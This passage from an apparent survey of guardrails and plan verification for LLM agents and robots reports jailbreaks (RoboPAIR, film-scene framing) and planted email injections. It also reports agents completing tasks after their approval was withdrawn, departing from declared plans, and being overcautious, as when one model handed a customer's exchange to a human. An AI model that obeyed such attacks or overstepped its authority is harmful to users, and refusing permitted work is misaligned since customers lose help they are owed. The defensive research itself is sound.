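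One of the agent designs added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. With the critic, violations ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% without it. The critic saw only the history that the agent saw and couldn't query the state itself. The researchers recommend a validator that blocks impossible actions, though they did not test whether agents would recover after being blocked.

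This study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. These models are old and were not trained for long reasoning, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The tasks were also simpler than real work in an important way, since only the agent's own actions changed anything.

Santos-Grueiro tested newer models on 18 tasks in which the facts did change. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it held. After the agent started, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Some agents received a notice, some had a tool for checking the current status, and some had neither. The numbers below are counts of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority. Those for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs that its provider's filters refused.

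| Model | No notice or status tool | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

All three models respected a change when they learned of it, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for changes. An airline that gives its agent a way to look up permissions therefore can't assume that the agent will use it, so a checker should fetch the permissions itself. The first column overstates the agents' carelessness, because in 22 of the 36 runs their ordinary tools could not have revealed the change. In the other 14 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority 8 times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 9 times.

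## Turning general rules into checks for the present situation

Before a program can check a plan against a rule, someone has to work out what the rule requires of the specific objects in the current situation, a step known as grounding. This is easy for the airline agent. The rule that the customer must not have flown becomes "Cancel-Resv(*x*) may run only after No-Flown(*x*) has returned true", and when the request arrives, a program replaces *x* with RES123.

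Other rules require more judgement. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* that "move forward" is a safe command for a robot in open space but a catastrophic one near a cliff. A rule such as "do not harm anyone" mentions neither moving nor cliffs, so it has no variable to fill in. The system has to work out which of the robot's actions could cause harm in that place, and many recent systems use an LLM to do this.

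Grounding uses the rule, a list of the actions the agent can take, the facts of the situation and, in some systems, the user's request. The output is a specification that refers only to those actions and facts. It will be wrong if the facts are wrong, if the writer overlooks an object that the rule covers, or if the formula doesn't mean what the rule means. A correct specification can also become wrong within minutes if the situation changes.

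### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a checker for robots whose plans come from an LLM. Before the robot starts work, its designers give RoboGuard rules in plain English and a description of the robot's functions, such as goto(destination). The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

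As it moves, the robot builds a map in the form of a graph whose nodes are objects, such as people or chairs, and regions the robot can enter. The edges show which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object. A separate LLM, the "root of trust", receives this map as text, together with the rules and the list of functions. It reasons in writing about what each rule means in this place, then writes specifications in temporal logic. It never receives the user's instructions, so they can't make it drop a rule.

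The specifications can refer only to actions that are possible on the current map. In Ravichandran and colleagues' example, the robot has one function, goto, and the map has two regions. That leaves two statements to build specifications from, which they call contextual propositions:

goto(region_1) and goto(region_2).

Suppose region_2 is a construction site. The rule about hazardous areas then becomes

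always ¬goto(region_2),

where ¬ means "not". The planner's output uses the same propositions, so a program can compare the two:

1. It translates the plan into a sequence *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ, with one item for each action.
2. It joins the specifications for all the rules into one formula, φ_safe, and converts that into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Some of the states are marked as accepting.
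3. It begins in the start state and feeds in the actions one at a time.
4. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot receives the plan. Otherwise, the program returns φ_safe in place of the plan.

The automaton for the construction site needs only two states. It starts in "no violation", which is accepting, and stays there when it reads goto(region_1). When it reads goto(region_2), it moves to "violation" and can't leave. The plan goto(region_1), goto(region_2) therefore fails.

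Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output of this procedure complies with φ_safe whatever the planner proposes. The theorem covers only the comparison with φ_safe, so if the LLM writes the wrong φ_safe, the program will still enforce it.

A formula in the LLM's instructions shows how easily this could happen. For rules against blocking a place *a*, the instructions suggest "always, if goto(*a*), then eventually ¬goto(*a*)", which is meant to require a robot that goes to an exit to leave it later. But any later action other than goto(*a*) satisfies this formula, so a robot could drive to the exit, report that it had finished, and stay there.

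### How well RoboGuard worked

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with SPINE, a planner that runs on GPT-4o. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. They tried every version in three simulated settings with randomly varied maps, for 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, uses an LLM to keep rewriting a request until the robot complies.

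| Attack | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request presented as a scene in a film | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with a full view of the map and RoboGuard's specifications | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot also completed all its harmless tasks, with and without RoboGuard. On a physical robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in every trial without RoboGuard and in none with it. In one trial, the attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no specification about them and let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard had to write a new specification to keep it from driving at them.

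Designers can also change the rules without rebuilding anything else. A simulated rescue robot has to look for people, so its rule set omitted the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

The remaining failures came from the specifications. The LLM sometimes missed a restriction because the rule involved timing or because an object had a less obvious use, such as a hammer used as a weapon. The written reasoning helped the LLM avoid these mistakes. In the office-building maps, 4.3% of RoboPAIR attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 12.8% when the LLM wrote specifications without reasoning first and 25.7% when the researchers also made its output more random. The extra randomness made no difference when the LLM reasoned first.

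Each round of grounding took one LLM call and about 4,300 tokens. The attackers that adapted to RoboGuard used 15 calls and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens per attack. This comparison makes RoboGuard look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the robot has to check every plan, including harmless ones.

Longer instructions are harder to write checks for. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) tested instructions that mix harmless and harmful tasks. They found that the specifications an LLM writes in a single pass can be incomplete or incorrect. In one example, RoboGuard let the robot leave an oven on with its door open.

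Their own system, RuleGraph, also grounds its rules without access to the instruction. It writes conditional rules in plain English, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife", because a ban on touching people would rule out too much. A later step reads the instruction, selects the relevant rules and drops any that would make a legitimate part of the task impossible. No attacks succeeded in their tests, and the robot completed the safe part of 84% of 97 long, mixed instructions.

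However, RuleGraph relies on an LLM to judge whether a plan obeys the rules, so it has no equivalent of RoboGuard's theorem. Dropping rules is also risky, because the LLM may mistake a harmful task for a legitimate one and discard the rule that forbids it.

### Writing a specification for each request

RoboGuard starts from standing rules. A personal assistant has fewer of these to go on, because what it may do depends largely on what the user has just asked for. Several systems therefore have an LLM write a new specification for each request. (Their designers call these "policies".)

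Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses the LLM to specify whether the agent may use each tool, set conditions on the arguments and give a reason. Ordinary code then checks every call against those conditions, so the text of a malicious email can't change how the calls are checked.

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The LLM bars the agent from deleting emails but allows it to send one if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The stated reason is that the recipient must be one of the work users on a list, but the condition on the address would accept anyone at the company, and even an outside address whose domain begins with "work.com". The two researchers rely on experts to catch mismatches between reasons and conditions, and suggest a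 simpler language for writing the conditions.

They tried Conseca on 20 office tasks with an agent that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Restriction on the agent | Tasks completed, average of five trials |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion allowed | 12.2 of 20 |
| Fixed: no changes allowed | 0 of 20 |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 |

The Conseca evaluation also included a planted email with instructions for the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems. The unrestricted agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out any requests in the urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one planted email.

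Conseca checks each call in isolation, so it can't distinguish the first email from the five-hundredth or require the agent to look something up before acting on it. Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues, adds a memory of what the agent has done and seen. Its specifications describe permitted sequences of calls: one call after another, a choice between calls, a repeated call, or two sub-tasks whose steps may alternate. They can also store a result and use it to check a later call.

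If the user writes "Pay my Acme invoice", the specification requires the agent to read the list of invoices first. The payee must be Acme, and the amount must match the invoice the agent has read. The LLM can write this specification before anyone knows the amount.

Sapien must also determine where the agent is in the sequence. Suppose the user wants one email forwarded and another answered, and the agent searches the inbox twice. Either search could belong to either sub-task. Sapien keeps both interpretations until a later call fits only one, and it denies any call that fits neither.

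Ordinary code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, Sapien asks an LLM a yes-or-no question and shows it only the two texts. Even if malicious text fools that LLM, the agent can't send the email to anyone but the permitted recipient, because the other conditions still apply.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then asking whether the specification allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a plain list of permitted tools, which an LLM also wrote for each request.

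| Test suite | Attacks blocked by a list of tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: 97 short tasks, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon: 108 long tasks, 212 attacks, one model | 32% | 65% |

The gap is wider on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task itself needs, so a list of allowed tools has to include them. Agents restricted by Sapien completed almost as many tasks as unrestricted agents did, finishing one to five fewer of the 97 tasks on AgentDojo. In both suites, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien missed depended on the meaning of some text, such as a false statement in a report that the user had asked for.

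### RefineAct and the missing condition

Sapien's specifications usually permit many ways to do a task. In *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026), an LLM writes out the plan as well. *RefineAct* first turns the user's instruction into a goal in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and then turns the goal into a list of tool calls with preconditions and postconditions. As the agent works through the task, a Prolog program checks each call before it runs.

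Their example is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The goal records the recipient, the amount, the $1,000 threshold and the need for a balance check. The plan has two steps:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | None | The balance is known |
| Transfer $500 to Alice, once the user confirms | The balance is known | The transfer is complete |

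If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the program blocks the call and prompts it to check the balance. But the plan doesn't require the balance to exceed $1,000, because the LLM left that part of the goal out when it wrote the steps. With $600 in the account, the transfer would pass every automatic check, and only the user's confirmation could stop it.

The program also records a step's postcondition as true as soon as it approves the call, so it enforces the order of the steps but doesn't confirm that each one worked.

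Batole and colleagues tested the program on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test suite in which an LLM simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The program mostly blocked steps taken out of order and attempts to finish early, and the agent corrected itself 68% of the time. But if the agent failed three times, it could make the blocked call.

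Part of the improvement may have come from better planning, since a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the steps for an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Failures remained common where the important conditions were hard to write down. Among agents that controlled physical devices, 48% of tasks still had a failure.

### Whose limits the specification enforces

Conseca, Sapien and RefineAct derive their limits mainly from the request, which makes sense when the user is the person the agent should obey. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien doesn't check whether a request is harmful or mistaken. RoboGuard instead assumes that the user may be the attacker, and keeps the request away from the LLM that writes the specification.

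The airline needs one specification based on the customer's request and another based on its own rules. If a customer asks to cancel RES123, the first would stop the agent from cancelling someone else's booking. But it would also allow the agent to cancel RES123 when the booking is 25 hours old, because the customer asked for that. The airline has to supply the rules for the second specification, and a plan should pass only if it satisfies both.

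### Writing specifications during development

Writing a specification at run time means trusting whatever the LLM produces. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, argue that developers should write specifications earlier. They had an LLM write specifications for the same functions several times, with its randomness set to the minimum. On a scale where 1 means identical, the results had an average similarity of 0.76, with 0.91 for structure but only 0.60 for meaning. If every user gets a slightly different specification, developers can't find an error once and fix it for everyone.

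The difficulty with writing specifications early is that the right one depends on what the user wants. Gong and colleagues' system, CSAgent, has an LLM predict the likely purposes for each function and write a separate set of conditions for each. For deleting a file, it might produce these:

| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Clear out temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
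| Remove a specific file | The user named the file, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Tidy up a large collection | The files are confirmed duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

Developers can review these conditions and correct them as problems come up. When a request arrives, another LLM reads it, picks the matching purposes from the list and extracts details such as a recipient's name. Ordinary code then checks each action against the conditions.

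On AgentDojo, 47% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 2.0% against CSAgent. Gong and colleagues also built an agent that wrote its specifications at run time, in the style of Conseca, and 4.8% of attacks succeeded against it. CSAgent also did better on two other test suites. This is reasonable evidence that careful preparation helps, although the researchers built both systems, and Conseca itself might have done better or worse.

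CSAgent still needs an LLM at run time to pick a purpose from a short list, which is easier than writing a specification from nothing. If the LLM picks the wrong purpose, the code will enforce the wrong conditions. When the list lacks the right purpose because no one predicted it, CSAgent blocks the action and asks the user or has the agent plan again.

Specifications prepared in advance can also be too strict for unfamiliar work. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that refines its specifications on sample tasks and attacks. When the refined specifications were used on a different kind of task, no attacks succeeded, but the specifications were restrictive enough to interfere with legitimate work. Specifications written by several different LLMs stopped nearly all attacks, but some left the agent much less useful than others.

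A company's written rules are a better starting point, because they don't depend on guessing what users will want. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that, before deployment, turns such rules into checks on tool calls. In its tests on AgentDojo, almost no malicious calls got through. One call, which created a calendar event, got through because the check was weaker than the clause it came from. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The check matched the written rules, which did not forbid this.

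### Preparing the rule and filling in the facts later

Developers can also divide the work, so that an LLM interprets the rule in advance and a program adds the facts at run time. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, do this for laboratory robots. One of their rules, for hydrochloric acid, is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations" (sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient in bleach). Their model turns it into a record with these fields:

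- **Type:** chemical incompatibility
- **Substances:** hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- **Actions covered:** pour, transfer and mix
- **Condition:** the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance
- **Severity:** high
- **Response:** block the action

Just before the robot pours, a program looks up what the container holds, because the contents may change every few minutes even though the rule stays the same all day.

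In simulated laboratory work, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when an untrained model wrote the records. It fell to 23.8% after Yang and colleagues trained the model on examples and added some fixed corrections. That is a useful improvement, but the rate is still high for a laboratory.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) applies the same idea to household robots. An LLM turned 20 safety principles into rules about categories such as "flammable" and "heat source". At run time, a rule applies to any object with the right label, including objects the developers never thought of. The checks therefore depend on how objects are labelled. A rule about weapons would not apply to a hammer labelled only as a tool, and the same could happen with RoboGuard.

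For the airline, dividing the work is the best option. Its rules refer to bookings, times and flights, and the tools supply those facts in a fixed form. Developers can review each specification once, and no LLM has to interpret the rules while a customer waits. A robot entering an unfamiliar building has a greater need for an LLM at run time, because nobody knows in advance what it will find there.

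### One language model setting limits for another

Having one LLM write limits for another can seem circular. If a model is too unreliable to make a bank transfer unsupervised, it is not obvious why anyone should trust a similar model to write the rules for transfers.

Tiffany and colleagues reply that the LLM that writes the specification sees only the request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker who plants instructions in an email can't reach it. They add that its job is much narrower, because it translates one request, while the agent may take dozens of steps and drift from the request.

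How far the first reply goes depends on what the writer reads:

| System | When the LLM writes the specification | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | While the robot works | Standing rules, the robot's functions and the map |
| Conseca | Once per request | The request, tool documentation and context that the developer trusts |
| Sapien | Once per request, and again for any part left open | The request and tool documentation, then any source the user told the agent to follow |
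| RefineAct | Once per request | The request and tool descriptions |
| CSAgent | During development | Tool documentation or source code |

RoboGuard provides the best evidence that separation works. GPT-4o both planned the robot's actions and wrote the specifications, so the fall from 92.3% to 2.3% can't be due to a better model. The two uses differed in the model's input and task. By contrast, the critic that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added to their planning agents was given the same history as the agent and made almost no difference. A second call to the same model seems to help much more when it is given different information from the first.

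The separation is never complete, though. RoboGuard relies on its map, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause failures. Sapien has to read the web page when the user tells it to follow instructions there, as with the TODO list. Tiffany and colleagues' security figures assume that the LLM follows its instructions faithfully when it reads only trusted material, so they can't show how often an attacker might reach the LLM.

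Separation also does not prevent mistakes that no attacker caused, such as the loose email condition in Conseca's example and the missing threshold in RefineAct's. In the Toolathlon tests, about 12 of the 75 attacks that Sapien failed to block succeeded because the LLM had written a looser specification than it could have. For instance, it sometimes named the folder the agent could write to but not the file.

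Keeping information from the writer can cause mistakes, such as when Sapien's LLM copied the hotel name from the request. The writer may also leave out a tool that the agent turns out to need.

The second reply, about the narrower job, holds up better because people can check and correct a short specification. This helps only if someone reads it. Conseca lets developers ask the user to approve each specification before the agent starts, but a user who had to read one for every request would soon stop reading them carefully.

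## Checking a whole plan before it runs

Once the rules are written as specifications, a program can check a plan against them before the agent calls any tool. At that point the airline agent has not looked up RES123, so the checker must show that the plan follows the rules whatever the booking's age.

Soteria, the system from He and colleagues, does this by treating the plan as a small program and proving things about it.

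### The plan as a graph

Soteria's planner writes in a simple programming language. A plan is a set of states, and on the way from one state to the next the agent makes at most one tool call. Variables hold the results so that later steps can use them. Some final states mean that the task is complete, and others mean that the agent can't safely continue. Here is one plan for cancelling RES123, which contains a mistake:

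| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | *resv* = Get-Resv(RES123) | Check age |
| Check age | *hrs* = Hours-Diff(booking time, current time) | Apply rules |
| Apply rules | None | Cancel if *hrs* ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel-Resv(RES123, reason) | Done |
| Done | None | End (request completed) |
| Not permitted | None | End (request refused) |

The two conditions in the "Apply rules" row are the plan's guards.

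A state can also call a sub-plan, such as a standard refund procedure, or ask an LLM to make a choice that is hard to program. If the LLM has to pick flights, for example, the plan specifies that its answer must contain at least one flight and that every flight must have enough seats. The checker assumes that the answer will meet this condition, and Soteria tests whether it does when the answer arrives.

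### Carrying facts from one state to the next

For each state *s*, the checker builds a formula Σ(*s*) that describes every combination of values with which the plan could reach that state. He et al. call this formula the symbolic state because it describes values by conditions instead of listing them.

Suppose an edge with guard *g* leads from *s* to *s*′ and calls tool *a* with arguments *v*, storing the result in *r*. Nobody has *r* yet, but the tool's contract limits what it can be. If Post(*a*, *v*, *r*) is the tool's postcondition and ∧ means "and", the formula for the next state is

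Σ(*s*′) = Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ∧ Post(*a*, *v*, *r*).

If several edges lead to *s*′, the checker builds a formula for each and joins them with "or", written ∨.

In the cancellation plan's formula at "Apply rules", *resv* is the record for RES123 and *hrs* is the number of hours between the two times. At that point *hrs* can still be any number the contract permits. The formula at "Cancel" adds the condition *hrs* ≤ 24, and the one at "Not permitted" adds *hrs* > 24, so the two branches cover every possible value of *hrs*.

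### The three checks

Soteria first checks that every tool call will satisfy the tool's precondition, Pre(*a*, *v*):

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ Pre(*a*, *v*),

where ⇒ means "implies". If a payment tool requires a positive amount, a plan fails this check when the amount comes from an earlier result that could be zero.

The next check is for progress, and it has two parts. For every state that is not final, Σ(*s*) must be possible to satisfy, since otherwise the plan contains a step that can never run. The guards *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ on the edges out of the state must also cover every case:

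Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ.

If the planner had written *hrs* < 24 for cancelling and *hrs* > 24 for refusing, a booking exactly 24 hours old would satisfy neither guard, and the agent would be stuck. A tester could easily miss that value, but it makes the formula fail.

Finally, Soteria checks compliance with the specifications on every path. Σ(*s*) is not enough for this, because many rules concern what the agent did earlier and not only what its variables contain now. The checker therefore keeps some extra records, which exist only during the proof:

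- a counter that numbers the steps
- a log for each tool that a specification mentions, with the arguments and result of every call
- a list of the tool results that each variable came from, for rules such as "the refund amount must come from the reservation record"

These records must satisfy every specification at every final state, including refusals. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove all three sets of conditions.

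### Finding the missing call

The plan above passes the progress check and respects the 24-hour limit. Its mistake is that it never calls No-Flown. The relevant specification is

for every call *c* to Cancel-Resv, there is a call *d* to No-Flown such that *d* comes before *c*, *d* and *c* have the same reservation number, and *d* returned true.

The plan has two paths. On the path to "Not permitted", the log for Cancel-Resv is empty, so there is no call *c* and the specification holds trivially. On the path to "Done", the log for Cancel-Resv has one entry but the log for No-Flown is empty, so no call can serve as *d* and the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool, so there is nothing to undo, and reports to the planner which specification the plan breaks.

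The corrected plan needs both a call to No-Flown and a guard that lets the agent continue only if the call returns true. The tool's contract allows it to return true or false, so a plan that ignores the answer still has a path where No-Flown returns false and the agent cancels anyway. The checker can confirm that the plan handles both possibilities before anyone knows whether the customer has flown.

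All this depends on the tool contracts being accurate and the plan having no loops. Dafny may also fail to prove a correct plan, since some formulas are too hard for it. If the planner uses up its retries without producing a plan that passes every check, Soteria still runs the plan that passed the most checks and relies on its step monitor to block violations.

### Later duties and dead ends

A step monitor could also have caught the missing No-Flown call by blocking Cancel-Resv when the agent tried it. Checking the whole plan has a clearer advantage when the problem comes later in the plan.

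Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that no program can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by approving or blocking each call before it runs, unless it also blocks acceptable behaviour. If the program allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A program that could hold the payment until the agent sends the confirmation would avoid this problem, unless the confirmation has to include a reference number that the payment generates.

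Some monitors narrow the gap. In a comparison of guards for agents, *MENTOR* (2026) gives full marks on this point only to a guard that tracks open duties and does not let the agent end the task while one remains. Such a guard doesn't help if the agent pays and the confirmation then turns out to be impossible. With a complete plan, a checker can determine before the payment whether every path includes a confirmation.

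He and colleagues' rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it works the same way. One agent without a guardrail broke this rule in a run of two calls, which listed a set of experiments and wrote the best result to a file. The write also broke another rule, because the agent had neither read nor listed the existing files first. A step monitor could have blocked the write for that reason, but when the agent failed to read the file back, there was no call to block.

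Checking the whole plan can also prevent dead ends. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel RES123 and book a later flight with two travel certificates, but the airline accepts only one per booking. A step monitor would allow the cancellation and then block the new booking, leaving the customer with no flight. A checker that had the whole plan would find the second certificate and reject the plan before RES123 was cancelled.

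The progress check helps less here than its name suggests, because a refusal counts as a proper ending. A plan that cancels RES123, finds no seats on the later flight and stops would pass, unless someone has thought to write a specification requiring the agent to look for seats first.

### How well Soteria worked

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline setting of τ²-bench, 114 from its online shop setting, and 43 from Toolathlon, a suite of long office and programming tasks. They compared it with four baselines. One only put the rules in the agent's prompt. The others were NeMo Guardrails, in which an LLM judges each call; AgentSpec, which applies programmed rules to each call; and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions as the agent works. AgentSpec used rules translated from Soteria's specifications.

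The table gives the safe success rate for the best of the four baselines in each case, followed by Soteria's.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

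Soteria came first in all 12 comparisons. In 8 of them, none of the three baselines that check single steps beat the agent with no guardrail. These baselines prevented some violations, but the agents often failed to find another way to finish the task.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain in the shop, mostly because it was too cautious without a guardrail. Preventing violations contributed little. In one task without a guardrail, a customer wanted to exchange an item. The agent made 11 calls to look up the customer, the order and the products, then handed the case to a human instead of making the exchange. Without a guardrail, it made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With a plan that named the change and its arguments, it made the change every time.

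Soteria's runs violated none of the specifications that its monitor enforces, but those specifications leave out some of the airline's rules. They describe tool calls and not the conversation, so none of them requires the customer's explicit yes. The cancellation specification accepts any insured booking, although the airline's rules require insurance that covers the customer's reason for cancelling.

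Some agents completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria than without a guardrail, counting tasks completed with violations. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guardrail and 8 with Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 7 to 4. Without a guardrail, only 5 of Opus's 13 completed tasks and 2 of Haiku's 7 were free of violations, so Soteria still has the higher safe success rate. Whether that makes up for the fewer completed tasks depends on the rules. Most of the violations were failures to read a file or folder before or after writing, and a company that considered those checks optional might well prefer the 13 completed tasks.

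The main results come from one attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing the planner 3 retries instead of 8:

| Method | Average safe success rate | 95% confidence interval | Average violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | 50.8% | 46.3–55.3% | 0 |
| AgentSpec | 48.0% | 45.5–50.5% | 4.4 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 37.6% | 31.7–43.5% | 21.2 |
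| No guardrail | 35.2% | 27.8–42.6% | 30.6 |

Soteria's interval overlaps AgentSpec's, so this test doesn't show that Soteria completes more tasks safely. The test was hard for Soteria because it had fewer retries and GPT-5.4-mini was the model with which AgentSpec had come closest to Soteria on the airline tasks. With the other three models, Soteria's lead was 26 to 44 percentage points, which is too large to attribute to chance, though He and colleagues report only one run for each.

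### What plan verification contributed

To find out which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues started with an agent that wrote a plan but did not verify it, then added one part at a time. They ran each version on the 50 airline tasks.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, not verified | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
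| Plus verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Plus prepared sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Plus step monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan was not enough on its own, since it removed only three violations for each model. The step monitor removed the rest and produced the biggest rise in safe success.

One reason is that Soteria normally gives the agent its plan as guidance. The agent can still choose any tool, and a proof about the plan doesn't cover calls outside it. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their declared plans, which suggests that this is a general problem. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in a fully verified plan. This would prevent such departures, including harmless ones. If a customer asked the agent to cancel RES123 and look up RES456, strict mode would refuse the lookup at any point where the plan didn't include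 it.

The other reason is that some plans never passed. Sub-plans made this much less common. With GPT-5.4-mini, they cut the median plan from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans eventually passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The experiment didn't test a step monitor with an unverified plan, so it is unclear how much of the final success rate depends on verification. The monitor might have done nearly as well with any sensible plan to fall back on when it blocked a call. AgentSpec, the nearest comparison, scored 50% and 36% on the same tasks, but it had no plan.

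### Moving a check from execution to planning

CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, protects agents from instructions hidden in emails and web pages. One LLM reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short Python program. A second LLM, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values such as an email address. CaMeL labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code uses these labels to decide whether to allow the call.

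CaMeL checks each call only when the agent reaches it, so an agent can do a lot of work on a plan that was bound to fail. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent that must obtain approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, the agent may spend a long time analysing the alert before the final call fails.

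CaMeLoT adds a check between planning and execution. It converts the plan, a Python program, into a graph and labels each step with the tool it calls, whether the arguments come from a trusted source, and which tools have already run. A model checker then searches every path through the graph for one that breaks a rule written in temporal logic.

In one example, the plan is to read the messages in a chat channel, ask the second LLM to find Bob's email address in them, and send Bob a message. The rule requires a message's recipient to come from a trusted source. CaMeLoT follows the "untrusted" label from the LLM's output to the recipient and rejects the plan before the agent has read anything.

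Some of CaMeL's rules can't move to the planning stage, because they depend on facts such as who has access to a file when the agent shares it. Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules for AgentDojo. They then ran both systems on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. For the other 75, the results were:

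| | CaMeL allowed the plan | CaMeL blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| **CaMeLoT allowed the plan** | 42 | 9 |
| **CaMeLoT blocked it** | 7 | 17 |

The two systems agreed on 59 of the 75 tasks, so much of CaMeL's checking can happen earlier. CaMeL still has to run afterwards to catch cases like the 9 plans that CaMeLoT allowed and CaMeL blocked. The table also shows that both systems are strict. None of these tasks contained an attack, yet CaMeLoT blocked 24 plans and CaMeL blocked 26. Nikolaou and colleagues had mostly switched off CaMeLoT's ability to send plans back for repair, and repair would probably have allowed some of the blocked plans to pass.

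Checking earlier also makes new kinds of rules possible. The researchers wrote a safe plan for the security agent and seven unsafe versions of it. In one, the agent opened an incident ticket but never closed it or passed it on, and in another it never disconnected the computer. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows a difference in what the two can check, but not how often that difference matters. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that an LLM wrote in response to requests such as skipping the approval because time was short.

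A plan that follows every rule may still not do what the user asked, so CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the request and check the plan against them. An LLM fills in simple forms, such as "*a* must eventually be followed by *b*", and ordinary code translates the completed forms into logical formulas. On the AgentDojo tasks, the LLM identified exactly the right set of required changes in 85 of 97 cases.

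CaMeLoT's graphs are less detailed than Soteria's. They show where a plan branches but not the condition that decides which branch runs, and they treat tools as black boxes with no postconditions. For RES123, CaMeLoT could confirm that No-Flown comes before Cancel-Resv, but not that No-Flown returned true or that the booking was under 24 hours old. It may also reject a safe plan because of a path that could never run. But it accepts plans with loops, which Soteria rejects. An agent that has to answer every email in an inbox needs a loop, since the number of emails isn't known in advance.

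### Asking a language model to judge the plan

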